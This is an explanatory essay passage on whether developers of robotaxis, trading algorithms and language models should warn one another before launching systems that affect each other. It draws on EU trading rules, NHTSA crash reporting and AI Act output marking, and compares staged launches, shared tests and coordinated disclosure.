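However well a developer prepares, its system will sometimes meet behaviour it cannot predict. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring the system during use and planning, for each alert, how to respond immediately, assess the problem and fix it.

A common safeguard is to define the conditions in which a system may operate, such as certain streets and weather, and to stop relying on it elsewhere. This would not catch an unfamiliar robotaxi on an ordinary street. Hodge and colleagues distinguish situations outside the permitted conditions from those within them that are rare in the training data, such as an unusual traffic sign. Another company's robotaxi is usually in the second group. It may look like any other car in each camera image, so a monitor would have to check how it behaves over several seconds.

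Such a monitor causes unnecessary stops. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 close encounters a day, of which 50 involve behaviour its software cannot handle. A monitor that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop the cars about 140 times a day, and only 40 of those stops would be justified. Raising the threshold would reduce the needless stops but miss more of the dangerous encounters.

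Stopping is also a poor response if the other car does the same. Each car may be safe on its own, but the two will block the street until someone intervenes. Each stopped car could wait a random time before moving. If both choose a delay between 0 and 20 seconds, and a car needs 2 seconds to make its intention clear, they start too close together 19% of the time. Delays of up to 60 seconds cut this to about 7%, but raise the average wait before the first car moves from about 7 seconds to 20. Remote staff could handle the remaining cases, but enough people would have to be on duty for times when many cars stop at once.

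A trading program's simplest fallback is to stop trading. This protects its owner, but if many programs do it while prices are falling, the remaining sellers have nobody to sell to. The five-second pause of May 2010 avoided that problem because the exchange stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

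## Whether developers owe each other advance notice

A developer could prepare much better for a rival's launch if the rival announced the date and described what would change. Some laws already require companies to disclose facts about automated systems. Those closest to an advance notice rule cover algorithmic trading and AI-generated content in the European Union, and crashes of driverless cars in the United States. None of these requires a developer to warn other developers before a launch.

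### What trading firms disclose

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and financial markets, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its home country's regulator and the regulator of any exchange where it trades this way. The notice covers only the firm's use of algorithms. The home regulator can then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests, and must share the answers with the exchange's regulator on request, but other trading firms receive neither the notice nor the answers.

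Exchanges learn about individual updates to trading algorithms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an exchange must require its members to test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. One test, conformance testing, checks basic functions, such as whether the algorithm can cancel an order and works properly with the software that matches buyers with sellers. Members have to run this test in the exchange's facility, and only the member that ran it gets the report.

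Members must also certify that they have tested the algorithm to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how they tested it. The exchange must provide somewhere to test, but members can test elsewhere, and the exchange does not have to check whether their method was adequate.

*General organisational requirements*, from the UK's version of the EU rules for firms that trade by algorithm, requires a firm to tell its own compliance and risk staff, as well as the traders responsible, about any change to how its systems work. The firm must also record the date and nature of each material change, who made it and who approved it. After a market crash, a regulator could use these records to find out which firms had just changed their software.

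ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace a data feed. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Its listed examples are all changes to the firm's own algorithm, suppliers or market access. They don't include a rival's new algorithm, although this can change the prices and volumes that a firm's model uses as much as a new data feed can.

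### Crash reports and marks on generated content

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of crashes in which an automated driving system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash within five days of learning that it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. For driverless cars, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies have until the middle of the following month to report most less serious crashes of driverless cars.

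NHTSA intends to publish most of this information, so other developers can learn from it, but only after a crash. A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold the details a competitor would need to work out why the car behaved as it did: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes damage or injury, or allegedly does, so a standoff like the one in Austin is not reportable if the cars never touch. But the order also covers a car that contributes to someone else's crash without hitting anything. If a Waymo stopped oddly and a Zoox swerved into a parked car, causing several thousand dollars of damage, Waymo would have to report the crash once it learned of it.

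According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency collects such reports to identify safety defects in particular vehicles and equipment. It could in principle also use them to find pairs of systems that drive badly around each other, but this fits the stated purpose less well if each system works well alone.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a form software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the starting dates as 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that day and 2 December 2026 for older ones. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* adds that providers need not go back and label content generated before 2 August.

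The later date for older systems comes from an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission has also published guidelines on Article 50. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have endorsed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the other parts of Article 50, which cover topics such as chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes.

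A mark can help a developer keep machine-made text out of its training data. But the mark comes with the text, so it gives developers no notice before the model launches. The required disclosure covers only the fact that the content is artificial and need not identify the model that produced it.

### The argument for a duty

Hammond and colleagues call for work on who is morally and legally responsible for harms that no single AI system causes. They also recommend drawing lessons from the regulation of financial markets. Neither they nor the regulators above propose a general duty for developers to warn one another. The argument that follows is therefore an original reconstruction, as are the objections and replies, except where they cite a source. It has four premises:

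1. Deploying a system can foreseeably harm other developers' systems and the people who use them.
2. The deployer knows about the change before anyone else does.
3. Warning the other developers costs little.
4. A warning lets them adapt in time to prevent some of the harm.

The argument also relies on the familiar moral principle that people who are about to put others at risk should warn them if they can easily do so. For example, a water company tells households before it shuts off their supply. If the premises are true, the principle applies to developers too.

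One objection to the first premise is that the effects of a deployment are hard to foresee. The selling program behind the 2010 flash crash followed one fixed rule, yet its owner presumably did not expect fast traders to speed it up by passing contracts among themselves. The effect of a large neural network on other networks is even harder to predict.

One reply is that the deployer can describe its own change and leave other developers to work out the effects. A robotaxi company could give the date, the district and the main differences in how its cars behave. This only partly answers the critic, because a duty based on foreseeable harm requires some reason to expect harm, and for most launches that reason is weak. The studies of real traffic described earlier did not measure whether one company's launch made another company's cars less safe, and the clearest failures between incompatible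 systems come from simulations. The evidence therefore falls well short of justifying a duty to announce every update.

The second premise is true of the launch date but less certain for the system's behaviour, since a retrained network may change in ways its developer notices only later. The developer may also not know whom to warn. The three robotaxi companies in Austin could easily keep a list of contacts, but a language model's output can reach anyone who crawls the web, and Google's researchers found that software teams often have users they have never heard of. Publishing the notice would solve this problem, but the notice would also reach people who might misuse it.

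### What a warning costs

A single warning may take little effort to send, but developers update their systems often. If ten companies each make one update a week and tell all the others, every company receives 468 notices a year. Most would be about changes that don't affect the company receiving them, and its staff might stop reading them.

Even simple reports take work. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on crash reporting, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. The earlier rules gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, so they needed staff on call over weekends and holidays, even though the agency often did not follow up for several days. A duty of notice would need a threshold to keep the work manageable. But any threshold would miss the gradual changes that ESMA warns about, because each is too small to report.

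A useful warning may also reveal trade secrets, which existing rules protect. Exchanges give conformance results only to the member that took the test, and NHTSA considers requests to withhold a car's software version. Describing how a robotaxi drives before its launch arguably gives away only a short head start, since rivals will see it on the road within days of the launch anyway. Secrecy matters more in trading, where other firms usually cannot see who placed an order and a strategy may lose its value once they know it.

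Competition law is a further obstacle to advance notice. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and authorities can treat an exchange of plans between rivals as a breach or as evidence of one. For example, if Zoox and Waymo told each other which cities they would enter next, when, and with how many cars, they could use this information to stay out of each other's cities. The danger is greater with pricing algorithms, because describing a new model may amount to announcing future prices.

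The companies could reduce this risk by leaving prices and fleet sizes out of the notice, or by sending it to a neutral body. Both options make the notice less useful. A company that wants to know whether Zoox's arrival changed how its own cars brake needs to know how many Zoox cars are on each street.

Finally, others can exploit advance notice. If the fund in 2010 had announced that it was about to sell $4.1 billion of futures, other traders could have sold first and pushed the price down before the fund started. A robotaxi company that announces that its new software always gives way encourages other drivers to cut in. If it described only harmless habits, it would leave out the fact that the car gives way, which is what another developer most needs to know to avoid a standoff.

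### How much a warning helps

To see what a warning could achieve, suppose a rival launches a system that makes a developer's model unreliable, and the developer takes 20 days to detect the problem and 10 more to gather data and retrain. The table shows how long the model is exposed, meaning in use alongside the new system without having adapted to it.

| What the rival provides | Days of exposure after the launch |
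|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| A warning, but no data | 10 |
| A warning, and data 4 days before the launch | 6 |
| A warning, and data 14 days before the launch | 0 |

The warning saves the developer the 20 days that detection would take, but the developer still can't start gathering data until the launch. Even a warning a year ahead would therefore leave 10 days of exposure, which only access to data before the launch could remove.

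In this example the warning saves more days than the data, but that depends on how long each step takes. A new robotaxi fleet is easy to notice, though learning how it behaves can be slow. In an earlier example, a company whose cars met a new robotaxi five times a day needed 100 days to estimate within 4 percentage points how often it gave way. If the company noticed the fleet after two days, it would be exposed for at least 102 days without a warning and at least 100 with one, so early data would matter far more than the warning.

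A warning can also make each day of exposure less harmful. Suppose an unprepared model loses 100 a day, and its developer can halve the loss by keeping its cars off narrow streets. Without a warning, the loss over 30 days is 3,000. With a warning, the developer can take the precaution from the first day, and the loss over 10 days is 500.

Early data have the same weakness as a backtest, because they are collected before the launch and don't include its effects. Recordings from a test track would show how the new car brakes, but not how human drivers respond to it or how it responds to the developer's own cars. A working copy of the new software to run in a simulator would be more informative, but its owner would be much less willing to share it.

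A duty that applies to everyone can also delay the developer's response to a rival's update. Suppose the law requires companies to share data 14 days before any substantial update. The rival shares its data, and the developer finishes retraining 10 days later, 4 days before the rival's launch. But the retrained model is also a substantial update, so the developer must share data about it and wait another 14 days. The retrained model goes live 10 days after the rival's launch, no sooner than if the rival had given only a warning.

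A longer notice period would not help. If the period is L days, the rival launches on day L and the developer's new model goes live on day 10 + L, so the exposure is always 10 days. Requiring only a warning would avoid this delay, because a company can announce an update before finishing it, whereas it can't share data about a model it hasn't trained. The law could exempt updates made in response to another company's notice, but the rival would then meet unannounced changes, and companies could pass off ordinary updates as responses.

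### Adapting to rivals as ordinary competition

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the duty. Companies harm their rivals whenever they launch better products, and nobody thinks a restaurant must warn its neighbours before it changes its menu. On this view, keeping up with rivals' systems is just part of running a business.

This view seems right when only the rival's profits are at stake. If a new video app changes people's viewing habits and a competitor's recommendations get worse for a month, the competitor has lost some business through ordinary competition. The view is less convincing when passengers or pedestrians are at risk, because they aren't competing with anyone and can't protect themselves by retraining a model.

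A defender of the ordinary-competition view could answer that each company is responsible for making its own system cope with odd behaviour. Human drivers also stop for no apparent reason, and a car that hits them was probably too close. Under EU trading rules, according to ESMA, a firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for compliance.

A developer's responsibility to adapt to changes in its data doesn't remove the deployer's responsibility to give notice of them, just as road crews have to put up signs even though drivers have to watch for holes. The case for a duty of notice is strongest where the deployer knows of a specific danger and a failure to adapt could injure people. It is weak for updates that are likely to harm only competitors' profits.

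### Telling a regulator, launching in stages and testing together

Other measures could achieve part of what notice would, often with less risk to secrets or competition.

| Measure | Who learns about the new system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to a regulator or exchange | A neutral body | Rivals still cannot retrain |
| Staged launch | Rivals, through a few encounters at first | Rivals also learn more slowly |
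| Shared test environment | Whoever receives the results | Companies must supply copies of their systems |
| Published behaviour | Everyone | Others can exploit it |
| Marked outputs | Anyone whose software reads the marks | Marks get lost, and come only after the launch |
| Identifiers for AI agents | Anyone who meets the agent | Agents can carry false identifiers or none |

A regulator that knows about planned updates can keep them from coinciding without telling any company what the others are doing. Simultaneous updates are among the hardest to tell apart afterwards. If ten companies each choose a random day in a 30-day month for their main update, the chance that at least two choose the same day is about 82%. Spacing the updates equally would still leave only three days between them, too few to separate effects that take 20 days to detect.

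As it stands, MiFID II would not provide advance notice of updates, because the regulators' standard notice covers only the use of algorithms. The exchange could provide it, since members must use its test facility before each substantial update.

Staged launches already have a counterpart in trading. Under *General organisational requirements*, a firm must set limits before it deploys an algorithm, including on the value of the algorithm's orders and the number of exchanges it uses. These limits reduce the damage an algorithm can do while others adapt to it, but they also slow that adaptation.

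Suppose a robotaxi company needs to record 200 encounters with a rival's new cars and then takes 6 days to retrain. If the rival launches its full fleet at once, the company has 50 encounters a day and is ready after 10 days and 500 encounters. If the rival starts with a tenth of its fleet, the company has 5 encounters a day and is ready after 46 days and 230 encounters. The slow start cuts the number of encounters by more than half, but no launch, however slow, can bring it below the 200 that the company needs to learn from. It also delays the rival's full launch by about six weeks.

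A shared test environment could provide those 200 encounters before the launch and quickly reveal incompatible driving plans like those in the corridor simulation by Qi and colleagues. The exchanges' test facilities are a partial model. The European Commission requires their simulators to reproduce real trading, including disorderly conditions, as realistically as possible, although exchanges may offer special test securities instead. But conformance tests check whether an algorithm works with the exchange's software, not whether it works with other members' algorithms.

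The confidentiality rule would also cause problems in joint tests. If firm A's new algorithm made firm B's algorithm misbehave, a report that went only to A would leave B unprepared. The operator could send each firm a report on its own system's behaviour, without revealing the other's code. But a firm that ran thousands of scenarios might still work out its rival's strategy from the results, so the operator would have to limit the number of tests.

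Hammond and colleagues ask for studies of how well multi-agent tests match real deployments. A joint test would be of little use if companies submitted old versions of their software or the simulator left out what causes failures on real streets.

### Published behaviour, marks and identifiers

A company could publish how its system behaves in situations where others need to know, instead of warning particular rivals. For example, a robotaxi company might announce that its car reverses on a narrow street whenever the nearest passing place is behind it. Two companies with incompatible rules could then discover the conflict by reading each other's announcements.

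Exchanges already publish some of their rules while withholding details that traders could exploit. A European Commission regulation requires them to publish their policies on halting trading in volatile markets, but not the exact settings that trigger a halt. A robotaxi company could likewise publish its rule for which car should reverse, but not how long its own car will wait. But a planner trained on examples may contain no such rule, so the company would have to add one or test how reliably the car follows the published rule.

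Marking outputs is the only measure in the table that a law now requires for AI systems in general. How much this helps a language-model developer depends on how many marks survive. Many data pipelines keep only a page's main text, so a mark stored elsewhere in the page's code would disappear along with the publication date. A mark hidden in the choice of words could survive that step, but rewriting the text might remove it.

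Suppose 240 of every 1,000 pages in a crawl contain AI text, close to the estimate by Visokay and colleagues for August 2026. If the AI text on 60% of these pages comes from systems that mark it, and half of the marks survive, a filter that removes marked pages would take out 72. AI text would remain on 168 of the other 928 pages, or 18%, which is about a quarter lower than the original share. In older crawls, pages from before the rule took effect will keep the share from falling much faster.

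An identifier for an AI agent is a label that lets others identify which system they are dealing with, and perhaps which version. Trading firms already keep something similar, though other traders can't see it. Under *General organisational requirements*, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order it sends.

Identifiers would help models adapt as well as help people investigate. A model that reads an identifier can learn each system's behaviour separately, as with the make of car in the example at the start. If the identifier included a version number, a developer would also know the date of each update, and wouldn't have to search a year of data for a sudden change.

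However, a developer could use identifiers to treat some systems worse than others. A car that recognised a cautious rival could learn to push ahead of it every time. Identifiers might be safer if only the regulator could link them to companies. But rivals would still need to group encounters by system to learn from them, and could soon work out from a car's appearance which company each identifier belonged to.

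### The comparison with software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing the details. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gets the warning to people who can act on it before it reaches those who would misuse it. It might also work as a model for warnings between AI developers.

A deployer has more responsibility than the researcher, who did not create the flaw and usually cannot remove it. The deployer causes the shift and can postpone the launch or change the system. It is also less clear who should make the fix. If one company's cars pull left for an ambulance and another's pull right, neither rule is a flaw by itself, and either company could change its rule.

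A security fix also usually doesn't affect the software of whoever found the flaw. But when a developer retrains its model in response to a warning, the new model changes the data that the sender's systems will meet, so one exchange of notices may lead to another.

The comparison works best when a company discovers in testing that its new system makes a particular rival's system fail. Suppose Zoox finds that a new way of merging repeatedly makes Waymos stop in the middle of a junction. Zoox has evidence of the harm and knows whom to tell. It can send recordings of the encounters without revealing its launch date or fleet size, so the message contains little that would help the companies avoid competing. Zoox could then delay the new behaviour while Waymo works on a fix, but only for a fixed period, so that Waymo can't block the change by doing nothing.

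This narrower duty would give companies a reason not to look for such failures, since they would only have to report what they found. Requiring joint tests before substantial updates would remove that incentive. Exchanges already have a similar rule, which makes every member test its algorithm whether or not it expects a problem.
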